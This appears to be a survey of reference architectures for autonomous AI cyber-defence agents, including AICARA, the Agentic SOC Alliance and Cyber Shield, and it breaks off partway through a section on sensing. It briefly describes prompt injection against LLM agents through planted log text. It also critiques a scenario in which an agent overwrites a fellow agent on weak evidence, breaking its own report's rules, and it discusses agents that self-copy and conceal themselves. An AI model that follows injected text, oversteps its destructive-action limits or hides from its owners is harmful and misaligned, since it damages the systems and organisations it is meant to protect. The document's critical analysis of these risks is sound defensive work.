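# Reference architectures for autonomous AI agents in cyber defence

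## What defensive agents do and what a reference architecture specifies

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software to detect intrusions into computer systems and act against them with little or no human involvement. Defensive agents are the programs that do this work. They sense the state of the system they protect, choose actions and carry them out with some independence from people. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes such an agent as "a doer, not merely a watcher". Most existing security tools mainly check files and traffic and raise alerts. Kott acknowledges that they also block suspicious connections and quarantine suspected malware, but they do little to plan a response of several steps or restore a damaged system, so people do that work.

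A reference architecture for defensive agents is a general design for software that could take over part of the work of cyber defence. It specifies the components an agent needs, the interfaces between them and the requirements each component must meet. Many concrete systems can share the same architecture.

### An intrusion in a conventional security operations centre

Suppose an attacker buys an accountant's password and, at two in the morning, signs in to her office computer through the company's remote-access service. From there the attacker connects to a file server and copies customer records to a machine outside the company. Misusing a valid account is a common way in. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which summarises the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations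 began by one of four routes, including misuse of valid accounts.

Every step leaves records, which security staff call telemetry. The identity system logs the sign-in and the address it came from, the accountant's computer logs the programs that start, the file server logs a new connection, and the firewall logs the volume of data going out. Much of the telemetry comes from endpoint tools, programs that run on each laptop or server and can also act there, such as by stopping a process or cutting the machine off from the network. The company's security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor its systems and respond to intrusions. It copies the telemetry into a central store, where software compares records from different sources and raises an alert when a combination looks suspicious.

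The night-time sign-in produces one alert in a long queue that includes many false ones. An analyst triages the queue, judging which alerts are real, how serious they are and who should deal with them. The sign-in alone could mean that the accountant is travelling. A second alert, for the connection to the file server, makes that explanation less likely, so the analyst opens the playbook for a stolen account, a fixed sequence of steps that colleagues wrote in advance. The steps might include ending the account's open sessions, disabling the account and isolating the computer. These are containment actions, which stop an intrusion from spreading. Recovery comes later, when staff reset the password, look for anything the attacker left behind and reconnect the computer.

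How well this works depends heavily on how soon someone reads the first alert. Some SOCs have analysts on duty around the clock, but in those that keep office hours, an alert raised at 2 a.m. goes unread until long after the records are gone.

### Four kinds of automation

Software can do some or all of the analyst's work, and the differences that matter most lie in what decides the next step.

The simplest defensive agents follow a fixed playbook. A person writes the conditions and the actions, and the software executes them. For example, a rule might disable any account that signs in from a new country and connects to a server within an hour. The software responds in seconds, and a reviewer can read in advance everything it could do, but the rule misses an attacker who waits more than an hour before connecting.

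A statistical detector uses past telemetry to estimate what normal activity looks like, then scores each new event by its distance from that norm. If an accountant usually opens forty files a day, opening three thousand in one night scores very high. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly summary of investigations by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, recommends a shift towards this kind of detection because attackers now change their infrastructure too fast for lists of known malicious addresses and files to keep up. But an unusual event is not always hostile, and a year-end audit may produce the same score as a theft. Someone still has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alert or an action.

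In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses actions using a policy, a function that takes the situation it observes and returns an action. Engineers have the program play many rounds against a simulated attacker on a simulated network. After each action it receives a numerical reward, for example minus one for every computer the attacker holds and minus a half for every service the defence has interrupted. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are successive rewards and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Engineers do not write the sequence of steps. The program may learn to isolate the file server first because doing so lost the fewest points over thousands of rounds. However, flaws in the simulation or the reward can lead to flawed behaviour. If the simulated network has no payroll run, for instance,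 training does not discourage the policy from interrupting one.

The newest kind of agent uses a large language model to choose each step. A program gives the model the alert, its instructions and a list of tools for tasks such as searching logs or disabling an account. The model requests a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model makes its next request. Such an agent can use evidence for which no rule or score has a field, such as a help-desk message mentioning that the accountant is in Lisbon this week. Because the model reads free-form text, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a file name or log entry and the model follows it as if it were an instruction.

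Real systems combine the four. Kott expects an agent to compare several plans when it has time and to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules when it has none, which amounts to a playbook inside a more flexible program. A detector counts as a defensive agent here only if its alerts trigger action, such as automatically disabling accounts, and even then it is a very simple one. More flexibility is not always better. For repetitive tasks, joint guidance on agentic AI from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies of four allied countries advises organisations to consider other solutions, which may carry less risk.

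### The case for acting without a person

The best-known argument for autonomy is the speed of attacks. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, tracks "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access and the move to another system. In the example, this is the time between the sign-in and the connection to the file server. Criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data began to leave within four minutes of first access. An analyst at her desk might triage an alert and disable an account in 29 minutes, but probably not in four.

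CrowdStrike sells automated defences and measures the intrusions its own staff see, so its figures need a second source. Mandiant's figures point the same way. Some criminal groups only break in, then pass their access to others who steal or encrypt data. Kutscher reports that the median time between the two stages fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this pattern appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations. The fall reflects a change of method, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. The figure measures the handoff and does not show that thefts are completed in 22 seconds. Still, a handoff this fast leaves a SOC no time to treat a minor malware alert as minor, so Kutscher advises defenders to give such alerts high priority, which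 makes the urgent part of the triage queue longer.

But Mandiant also found that median dwell time, the time an intruder spends inside a network before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days for espionage. An agent that can isolate a computer in one second is of little use while an intrusion remains undetected. The speed argument is therefore strongest for containing fast criminal intrusions that existing tools already detect, and much weaker for slow ones.

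Sources disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. CrowdStrike attributes much of it to AI, whereas Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and blames ordinary human and systemic failures for the vast majority. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates it highly likely that AI will increase the speed and scale of attackers' operations. However, Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The case for faster containment does not depend on settling this disagreement, because human criminals already averaged 29 minutes in 2025 with whatever tools they had.

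Kott relies more on two other arguments. The first is that skilled defenders are scarce while the number of systems to defend keeps growing. He supports this by citing the spread of robots and self-driving vehicles, which are designed to have no defender on board, rather than a count of unfilled jobs. The second concerns communications. Much of today's defence is remote, with sensors sending data to a centre and people there sending back corrections. Capable malware may cut or falsify that link early in an attack, and a vehicle attacked at high speed may need a response within seconds. In such cases, only software on the vehicle can respond. This argument is persuasive for military platforms and cars. It applies less easily to an office with an on-site SOC, although Kutscher describes ransomware groups that attack identity services and the software that manages virtual machines, on which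 a SOC may depend.

### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made the main counterargument in September 2026. The summary of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. His reason is the consequences of failure, and has little to do with the quality of the models. An attacker whose tool crashes the file server loses a foothold and can try another company, but a defender whose agent crashes it interrupts the business that the SOC exists to protect. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the obstacles to automated defence are therefore mostly organisational, and that defenders who imitate attackers' tools "risk breaking things".

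Established defensive work avoids much of this danger because it is done away from live systems. Testers examine an application before it goes into service and report its weaknesses to the developers. Chismon points out that a SOC exports data from live systems to a separate platform and looks for malicious activity there, after long preparation that includes legal agreements. An agent that disables accounts acts directly on live systems, and it needs knowledge that many companies lack. For example, the accountant's credentials may run an overnight payment job that a colleague set up years ago, so disabling them to stop the intruder would also stop salaries from being paid. Chismon wants research on such questions, including whether AI can analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. The NCSC proposes to rate defensive actions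 by risk and automate the lowest-risk ones first. Many of these only advise a person.

Kott acknowledges that nothing can guarantee an agent will preserve the data and functions of the computer it defends, and writes that users have to weigh that risk against the losses they would suffer if it did nothing. He and Chismon disagree about where to begin, largely because Kott has in mind a vehicle with nobody aboard who could help, while Chismon is thinking of an organisation with staff and services to keep running. In the example, the answer may differ from one action to the next. Ending the accountant's session by mistake delays her by a few minutes in the morning, while isolating the file server by mistake stops work for everyone who uses it.

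### What a reference architecture specifies

A product design specifies everything a maker needs to build one system, including the database and the AI model, whereas a reference architecture leaves such choices open. For example, a reference architecture might require a permission gate between the AI model and the tools. The gate is a component outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each action the agent requests. One maker could build it as a cloud service and another as a module in a vehicle's computer, and both would fit the architecture.

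A standard is usually narrower and more exact than a reference architecture. A recognised body publishes it, and an outsider can check a product against it clause by clause. It might specify the format of the message that one company's agent sends to make another company's firewall block an address. A reference architecture can cite standards for its interfaces, but agreement with the architecture itself is looser and proves less, because an agent may contain every part in the diagram and still defend badly. Kott, who helped to write the NATO group's architecture, AICARA, calls it a step towards a solution and a common vocabulary, and expects implementations to "differ dramatically".

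An architecture for defensive agents has to cover at least seven matters:

- Sensing. The agent needs telemetry from wherever an intruder may be, and a way to turn it into a judgement. Gaps are common: Kutscher notes that routers and remote-access devices typically lack endpoint tools, and that logs kept for 90 days cannot show how an intrusion of nearly 400 days began.
- Response. The design must include a repertoire of actions, a method of choosing among them and a check on whether each had its intended effect. Kott counts recovery as part of the task.
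- Permissions. For each action the architecture must provide a way to state when the agent may take it alone. The aim is to limit the blast radius, the set of systems and services that one wrong or malicious action could damage. NCSC advice in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* is never to give an agent unrestricted access to critical systems.
- Oversight. The design needs oversight points, places in the agent's process where a person can approve, veto, correct or stop it. The same NCSC guidance tells organisations to settle before deployment who can stop the agent. Kott thinks that people who step into a fast-moving operation will probably make it worse, and would have them adjust the agent's goals and constraints instead.
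- Interoperability. Agents and tools from different makers need common messages, and Kott adds a protocol for handing control from an agent to a remote centre and back. Between organisations the problem becomes one of federation, in which agents cooperate while each stays under its owner's authority, as the UK's planned Cyber Shield would require according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.
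- Scale. An arrangement that works for one agent on one laptop has to work for thousands, including on the day when one false signal reaches all of them.
- Resistance to compromise. Kott expects malware to hunt for the agent and destroy it, and so wants the agent to conceal itself. An attacker may prefer to take it over: CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organisations in which intruders had fed malicious prompts to legitimate AI tools, though it does not describe these as defensive agents. Concealment also has a cost, because an agent that hides from malware must remain fully visible to its owner.

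## Published designs, from NATO's agent to the UK's Cyber Shield

IST-152, a NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019, wrote AICARA to cover most of these matters in a single design. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, call it the first of its kind. The report is about 150 pages long and substantially revises a version from March 2018. The designs that companies and the UK government announced in 2026 are far less detailed. They mostly state what defensive agents should achieve, not how their parts would work together.

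### An agent for a vehicle out of radio contact

Kott and colleagues limit the problem to one military platform, such as a vehicle, ship or drone, with one or more computers on board. Malware has taken over, or may have taken over, at least one of them. The enemy is jamming the radio, or the crew is keeping radio silence to avoid detection, so the platform cannot rely on a remote SOC. Any people on board have other work to do and seldom know how to hunt for malware.

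In one example, the malware enters a parked vehicle through maintenance equipment, then searches the internal network for the battle management system, the computer that handles orders and reports. Kott and colleagues support their concern with a 2018 US Government Accountability Office report, which found that nearly all major weapons programmes that underwent operational tests between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could threaten a mission.

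The agent has the narrow task of protecting the platform's computerised functions against malicious code that is already inside. It does not search friendly software for flaws and fix them, the way programs did in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

From this setting, the group derives 17 requirements, 14 worded as "shall" and three as "should". The agent shall work without outside help when necessary, make multi-step plans that an adversary would not easily guess, and weigh the risks and benefits of destructive actions such as deleting software. It shall keep its own model of its surroundings, cope with limited memory and processing power, and stay hidden from malware. A human controller, on board or remote, shall be able to observe, direct and modify its actions when circumstances permit. The three "should" requirements are that the agent collaborate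 with other agents, learn, and be able to copy itself to another friendly computer.

None of the 17 requirements includes a number, so a developer cannot tell from them how many false alarms are tolerable or how fast the agent must respond. One reads, in full, "The agent shall be resistant to compromise." Some requirements also conflict in practice. For example, malware may notice an agent that reads its sensors constantly, so Kott and colleagues suggest that the agent read them only on demand when stealth matters. They concede that an agent doing so may cut itself off from outside orders, which would violate the requirement for a human controller.

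The agent's ability to copy itself revives an old dispute about "good viruses", programs that spread from machine to machine to repair them. Security researchers rejected the idea years ago. Kott and colleagues answer that their agent would spread only under explicit conditions, between computers that have agreed to receive it, and only in military settings, where the alternative may be death or destruction. This answer holds only if the conditions can be enforced, and Release 2.0 does not explain how to enforce them.

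### Five functions and their data

AICARA has 14 components, derived from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Kott and colleagues describe the agent's work as five functions:

- Sensing and world state identification. The agent collects data about itself, its host computer and its surroundings, then judges whether the situation contains an anomaly or a risk.
- Planning and action selection. It works out several possible responses and chooses one in light of its goals and of what the platform can carry out.
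- Action execution. It carries out the chosen plan, checks that each step ran and watches the effects.
- Collaboration and negotiation. It exchanges information with other agents, a command centre or a person, and tries to agree a joint plan.
- Learning. It uses the results of past actions to improve the other four functions.

These functions draw on stores of knowledge that Kott and colleagues call data services, because each one processes data as well as holding it. The world model describes the agent, the system it defends and the known threats, in both healthy and degraded condition. It might record that the navigation computer normally exchanges data with the autopilot and never with the radio. The current state and history service records how far the present situation departs from the healthy one, along with earlier situations and what the agent did about them. The world dynamics service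 holds rules for how one state leads to another, each with an estimate of confidence. The agent should be able to use these rules to predict which systems will stop working if it closes a certain network port.

The component list also includes a fourth store, for goals, but the chapter on data services does not describe it. This is a serious omission, because the goals determine whether the agent prioritises the crew's safety, the mission or the integrity of its data. Kott and colleagues' topics for further research include the formal language for goals and the question of when someone may overrule those goals.

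### From a percept to an executed plan

A percept is one item of information that the agent obtains, such as a change to a file. The state is the full set of facts about the agent's environment, most of which it has to infer. In one example, the agent infers a state in which the vehicle is in combat, a system file no longer matches its stored fingerprint, and the radio has sent a new kind of transmission.

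Sensing produces the percepts used for this judgement. It puts data from different sources into a common form and removes duplicates, including in data from friendly agents, since an enemy may have planted some of it. World state identification then compares the result with the healthy state. It can request more data from sensing if the picture is incomplete, and it triggers planning if it finds a risk.

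Planning uses two functions. The first, f_a(s), returns the actions feasible in state s. Here the agent can do nothing, shut down radio Y or shut down the whole computer system. The second, f_w(s, a), returns the states that could follow from taking action a in state s, with their probabilities where possible. For example, shutting down radio Y might lead to a state in which the vehicle is still in combat and weapon system Z has failed. The agent applies both functions to each new state, building a tree in which every path from the root is a possible plan.

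The tree grows quickly. With three actions available at each step, there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences of five actions. Kott and colleagues expect a real agent to have thousands of actions, and with 1,000 there are a billion sequences of three. They acknowledge that the agent has to prune the tree and suggest a trained neural network as an alternative to building it.

Action selection receives plans as planning produces them and ranks them by criteria such as cost, risk and time to take effect. It can also send a plan back for refinement. When the vehicle is in combat, action selection takes one of the first plans it receives, but in a quiet period it can wait for better ones. Action execution then sends the orders, each of which must either complete or change nothing. It also records in a shared working memory what sensing should watch for. If the results are poor, world state identification triggers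 planning again.

Much depends on f_w. If the agent does not know that weapon system Z needs radio Y, it may choose a plan that disarms the vehicle during a fight. An office agent faces the same problem with the accountant's overnight payment job. Kott and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn such dependencies by experimenting while the vehicle is parked, for example by closing a port, seeing what stops working and opening it again. They acknowledge that this would be inappropriate in most military situations, and few companies would want it done on a working payroll system.

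Learning could fill some of the gaps. In the simplest of Kott and colleagues' three sketches, the agent stores past episodes, each with a value for the state it led to. Suppose the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and wants a result worth at least 0.75. If it finds an episode in which actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 led to a value of 0.83, it takes actions 6 and 52 next. As Kott and colleagues acknowledge, the sketch ignores what the agent observed along the way. The agent could therefore repeat actions that solved a different problem. They also leave open whether an agent should learn during a mission. It could rely entirely on knowledge loaded beforehand, record new attacks only for later reporting, or change its behaviour as it goes.

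### "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA"

An appendix by Michael De Lucia, Allison Newcomb and Alexander Kott follows one agent, Blue-17, through an attack. Its timings are invented. Blue-17 defends a single device, such as an Android phone, on a battlefield network. Blue-19 and Blue-23 defend neighbouring devices, and the command node, Blue-C2, coordinates all three. Red-35 is enemy malware.

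The malware Red-35 enters the device at 0.1 seconds, and Blue-17 does not detect it. At 0.2 seconds Red-35 starts work, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity. Almost at once, Blue-17 sends Blue-C2 an encrypted request for instructions, split into small pieces and hidden in ordinary traffic. The enemy is disrupting communications and no answer comes, so at 3 seconds Blue-17 asks its two neighbours for recommendations. They receive the request at 5 seconds, but by 10 seconds no reply has reached Blue-17.

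Blue-17 then acts alone. Because it is not confident in its own detection, it does not delete Red-35 but diverts it at 12 seconds into a honeypot, a decoy system where it can observe the attacker. Blue-17 waited for replies for nearly ten of those 12 seconds. CrowdStrike has recorded a breakout in 27 seconds, so real delays of this length would use up a large part of the time available for containment.

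Blue-23's reply finally arrives at 23 seconds, with an invalid digital signature. Blue-17 rejects the reply and concludes that Blue-23 is compromised. At 28 seconds it quarantines Blue-23, then overwrites it with a fresh copy of a defensive agent. Blue-23's device accepts the copy because the software managing the agent there can authenticate it.

Blue-17 is much more careful with the enemy than with Blue-23, a fellow agent. An invalid signature shows that something is wrong with the message, but Blue-23 could still be healthy if an attacker forged the message or a poor radio link damaged it. The appendix has Blue-17 conclude that Blue-23 "may be compromised", then treats the compromise as a discovery without any new evidence. If real agents followed this procedure, an attacker might get them to erase one another just by sending bad replies in their names. The last step also appears to break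 a rule in the main report, which allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides.

De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott discuss safeguards. An agent might need approval from several nodes before it copies itself, or it might have to delete itself if it finds that it has left its own network. They mention the Morris worm and Stuxnet, which both spread further than intended. They also write that a fully autonomous agent has to be highly confident in its detections, but Blue-17 is not when it diverts Red-35. They worry too that Blue-17 might learn that asking Blue-C2 is pointless and stop doing so, which could happen in the scenario because Blue-C2 never answers.

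### One agent or many

Kott and colleagues do not settle whether an AICA is one program or several. They describe three ways to build it:

- A society of specialised agents. Each agent performs one function, such as sensing or planning, and together they do the work of a complete AICA. If malware disables the planner, the chain breaks, and something must replace the planner and recover what it knew. The heavy traffic between specialists may also give them away.
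- A swarm of complete agents. Each agent can perform every function, and the swarm responds to an attack collectively. It is unclear how a collective decision would emerge, or whether a swarm would be easier for malware to notice.
- One collaborative agent. A complete agent defends its own territory and contacts others when it needs to and can. Kott and colleagues ask how different this would be from detection agents that already exist.

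They don't recommend any of the three. The choice depends on factors such as the system's layout and secrecy, its computing power and the budget. However, their chapter on collaboration assumes the third option, since it requires that every agent can solve a problem alone. Blue-17 works the same way.

Within a vehicle, a master agent could evaluate all the data and give orders to simple clients on each subsystem, but the whole defence would then depend on the master. Agents could instead coordinate as equals, which requires more complicated communication but lets some keep protecting part of the vehicle if others fail.

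Another appendix describes AMDS, a small prototype that deceives malware. It recognises known malware files by their fingerprints and has a single playbook, which installs a file-transfer program and fills it with false passwords for the malware to steal. AMDS has no collaboration component, but its designers consider it an instance of AICARA because its modules correspond to sensing, planning and execution, a standard that many existing security tools would also meet.

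### What Release 2.0 leaves open

Kott and colleagues are frank about what they did not design:

- Communication. Release 2.0 does not specify the exchange protocol between agents, how they negotiate or how they raise an alarm. It names candidate message formats without choosing between them.
- Discovery. The agent needs a way to find friendly agents and recognise impostors. The report names services for this but does not specify the mechanism.
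- Joint plans. Several agents, or an agent and a command centre, may need to combine their responses. Kott and colleagues have not studied how they would divide the work.
- Revision of plans. The component for "execution adjustment" is meant to change a plan if a step fails or does harm, but the release does not study how to update a plan that is already under way. An agent that has shut down radio Y and sees weapon system Z fail has no defined procedure for what to do next.
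- The agent's own security. The release does not describe how an agent monitors and manages its own security. An appendix on trust recommends a security chip that checks the software when the device starts, but notes that this check does not detect an attack on software that is already running.

The last two gaps are the most troubling for an agent that acts alone. Communication protocols are less urgent if the radio is jammed, but an isolated agent still has to recover from its own mistakes and notice when an attacker has altered it. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott propose running the agent outside the operating system it protects, separated from it in hardware, so that malware could neither see the agent nor feed it false information. This would help, but the agent would still need access to the device's files, and its action component has administrator privileges.

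The group's roadmap leaves these problems until late. Planning, execution and some resilience under attack come first and take about two years. Adaptive learning takes another three. Collaboration between agents, work with people and assurance that the agent is trustworthy come in a final phase of three to four years. If work had begun when the report appeared, the last phase would have ended in 2027 or 2028. The group judged that the necessary techniques were not far beyond the research of the time, but Release 2.0 contains no test of a complete agent. Researchers have since built a prototype and tried it in a NATO exercise.

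### The Agentic SOC Alliance's three layers

AICARA's agent has to work alone, whereas an office agent can usually reach the SOC, cloud services and a person. The Agentic SOC Alliance has a vendor proposal for the office setting. SecurityInfoWatch's *ExtraHop Launches Agentic SOC Alliance to Advance Autonomous Security Operations* lists 15 founding companies, including CrowdStrike and ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring. The alliance describes its blueprint as a starting point and invites others to help develop it.

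The context layer is a continuously updated map of the organisation's computers, identities, connections and behaviour. It draws on data from the network, endpoint tools, identity systems and threat intelligence, so an AI model can work with organised information instead of scattered logs. The harness layer runs the workflows and tools, keeps the agents' memory, enforces permissions, requests human approval and records what happened. The model layer does the reasoning for triage, investigation and response. An organisation can replace the model without redesigning the other two layers.

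In the stolen-password case, the context layer would link the night-time sign-in to the new connection to the file server. The model might then request that the accountant's account be disabled, and the harness would check whether the agent may do that without a person's approval. The harness therefore acts as a permission gate, although the design doesn't use that term. This improves on AICARA, in which rules of engagement govern destructive actions but no separate component enforces them. Because the gate is outside the model, an attacker who manipulates the model through prompt injection still has to get past the harness.

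The proposal is weaker at predicting what an action will do. The context layer resembles AICARA's world model and its record of the current state, but SecurityInfoWatch describes nothing like world dynamics, the rules for making such predictions. The telemetry must capture the fact that the accountant's credentials run the payment job before a map can show it, and the map still does not show what happens to salaries if the job fails. The announcement also does not discuss retesting when the model is replaced. A new model may respond to the same alert with a different request, so an organisation would need to test the whole agent again even though the rest of the design has not changed.

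The founders have an obvious commercial interest. ExtraHop, for example, argues that agents need a real-time map and also supplies one. The division into layers may still be sound, but the evidence for it so far consists of endorsements. Jason Dewez, head of information security at the payments company Fiserv, told SecurityInfoWatch that he is aiming for a "target state" of detection, containment, response and recovery at machine speed.

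### Microsoft's Project Perception

Microsoft announced Project Perception in July 2026. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils First Specialized AI Security Model For Cyber Defense*, three groups of specialised agents work in a closed loop, and red-team agents probe an organisation's systems for ways in. The system continuously analyses risk across identities, endpoints, applications, data, cloud services and AI systems. In AICARA's terms, it is a society of specialised agents, although its agents also look for weaknesses that an intruder has not yet used.

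At the same time, Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the first security model it has trained itself. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that the model handles about 95% of the work in MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding vulnerabilities, and that harder tasks go to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This division of labour makes sense for an agent that has to examine many events cheaply. Microsoft says the two models together score 95.95% on CyberGym, compared with around 83% for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

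CyberGym measures whether an AI system can write working exploits for known software flaws. Microsoft reported its agents' scores itself. A high score supports the claim that the agents can find and demonstrate weaknesses, but it does not show whether they can recognise an intrusion in progress or contain one without disrupting operations such as payroll.

### The UK's Cyber Shield

Cyber Shield is the most ambitious of the four designs and the furthest from completion. The NCSC is developing it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Computer Weekly. Anne Keast-Butler, director of the UK's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, according to SecurityWeek, and the NCSC published more detail on 7 July. The target is an operational system within five years, covering sectors such as energy, water, healthcare,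 transport and finance, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

"Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks in real time. Infosecurity Magazine lists six functions that the system will need:

1. AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use with confidence on live systems at scale.
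2. Federated agents that take part in national operations while each organisation controls its own, and that communicate securely.
3. Agents that find and mitigate vulnerabilities in numbers beyond what people could handle.
4. Agents that use information shared between organisations in real time to detect and contain attackers.
5. Automated national scanning of the internet addresses of critical UK systems for exposed vulnerabilities.
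6. Automated workflows for rapid national measures, such as blocking known malicious domains.

These functions differ greatly in difficulty. Blocking listed domains follows a fixed playbook, however many networks apply it, and scanning for exposed systems does not require an agent to change anything. The first function is a research problem, and the third and fourth depend on it, because few organisations would let an agent alter live systems unless they could rely on its judgement. Futurescot reports that some of the six functions need further research. Even the simplest has risks, since one wrong entry on a national blocklist could cut off a legitimate service across the country.

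The NCSC plans to develop the system in stages. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents that would first identify vulnerabilities and threats, and later move towards fixing them automatically. Government and critical infrastructure organisations would try new capabilities in targeted areas before any commercial versions followed. In September, ITPro reported that a "problem book" of research questions was still to come. The agency's annual review, in the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), calls the work a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response". All six functions are therefore still plans for the national system and don't show that it works.

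The NCSC admits to "significant delivery challenges". Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ told Infosecurity Magazine that the hardest part would be persuading government, infrastructure operators and private industry to share intelligence that others can trust and act on. This doubt applies directly to the second and fourth functions. An agent at a hospital gains little from a national network if a bank that saw the same attacker an hour earlier does not share the information.

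Two other critics, in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, are more concerned with what happens after detection. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks whether anyone will prioritise and fix the flaws that a large-scale scanner finds. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that a wrong defensive action in a hospital or an industrial plant can be as disruptive as an attack. He wants clear accountability for automated decisions, strong safeguards around response actions and a realistic view of old equipment. All three critics work for companies that sell security products or training. They support the project in principle but question whether it can be carried out. The six functions do not resolve their doubts; the first requires reliable AI but does not specify who would be liable when it fails.

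In September, Chismon told organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way rather than wait for agentic defence. For the accountant's company, that means fixing known weaknesses now, regardless of what happens to Cyber Shield by 2031.

The table compares the three general designs on the seven requirements an architecture has to cover. It leaves out Project Perception because that is one company's system, not a design for other developers to follow. In the table, "specifies" means the design gives inputs, outputs or steps that a developer could build from, and "mentions" means it only names the requirement.

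| Requirement | AICARA (2019) | Agentic SOC Alliance (vendor proposal, 2026) | Cyber Shield (government plan, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Specifies components and data flow | Mentions the data sources and a shared map | Mentions national scanning and shared detection |
| Response | Specifies planning, selection and execution; leaves out revision of a plan under way | Mentions workflows and tools | Mentions mitigation, containment and blocking |
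| Permissions | Mentions rules of engagement | Mentions permissions in the harness | Mentions control by each owner |
| Oversight | Specifies one exchange with a command centre; otherwise mentions a human controller | Mentions human approval and audit trails | Mentions explainable AI and control by each owner |
| Interoperability | Mentions candidate protocols | Mentions an open architecture and replaceable models | Mentions secure communication between federated agents |
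| Scale | Mentions swarms | Mentions enterprise scale | Mentions national scale |
| Resistance to compromise | Mentions stealth and trust checks; leaves out monitoring of the agent's own security | Omits | Mentions secure communication only |

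## Sensing: from raw telemetry to a judgement about an intrusion

A defensive agent has to infer from telemetry whether an attacker is present and how far the attack has gone. It collects the telemetry, converts it to a common form, links each event to a machine and a person, and then estimates what the attacker has done. Errors in the early steps usually carry through to the estimate, and the agent may then isolate the wrong computer or dismiss an alert about a real theft.

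### Collecting, converting and linking records

Telemetry comes from four kinds of source, each with its own blind spot:

- Endpoints. These records give the most detail about programs and files, but each covers only one machine.
- Networks. Traffic records also cover devices without endpoint tools, but encryption usually hides the content.
- Identity systems. A thief with the right password produces an ordinary record of a successful sign-in.
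- Cloud services. The provider logs access to mail, files and settings, but the customer gets only the records that the provider offers and that someone has switched on.

*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why one source is rarely enough. A web application's log contains a request with a command that would print a Linux machine's list of user accounts, followed by a code meaning that the server answered normally. Someone clearly tried an attack, but an agent with only this log could not tell whether the command ran and the list was stolen. The host's audit log shows that the command ran, and the network traffic shows a list of accounts in the reply.

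Conversion gives every event the same fields, typically a time, a subject, an action and an object, whichever product recorded it. Published data standards define some of these sets of fields. Conversion also shrinks the data. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-minute attack that produced 1,782,760 raw log lines, which a standard tool reduced to 3,189 lines of subject, action and object.

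The shorter form does not suit every model. Anand and colleagues had language models search logs from five attacks for persistence, meaning changes that let an attacker keep access to a machine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five cases in the raw logs with no false alarms, but only four in the converted logs, with eight false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini found two in the raw logs and four in the converted logs, with one false alarm. Five attacks are too few to rank the two forms, but the result suggests that conversion can remove useful detail as well as clutter. A developer should therefore test conversion with the model the agent will use.

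Linking is hard because the accountant may appear as an email address in the identity system, a number on her laptop and a temporary network address on the file server. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) represents the links as a graph whose nodes are alerts and entities such as accounts, machines and files. Each alert connects to the entities listed in it. An investigator can start at the alert for the night-time sign-in, move to the accountant's account and from there reach the alert for the file server.

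Some of those links are unreliable. Equipment that translates network addresses can make one connection look like two, because the firewall and the host log different endpoints. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by recording extra identifiers during their simulated attacks, which a company cannot do after an intrusion. Clocks also differ, and Anand and colleagues found that the documented attack times in a large public dataset often differed from the logs by several seconds. If the remote-access service has since reassigned the accountant's temporary address to a colleague, an agent with an old address table will isolate the colleague's computer.

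### Estimating a hidden state

Even perfectly linked records do not reveal the true state of the network, because sensors cover only part of it, attackers delete logs, and the same record can fit several explanations. The accountant's sign-in looks the same in the identity log whether she or a thief typed the password. AICARA's agent compares the current situation with a world model of the healthy system, but a difference alone does not show how likely an intrusion is.

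Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. In its simplest form, the odds of an intrusion after a new piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | intrusion) / P(evidence | no intrusion)

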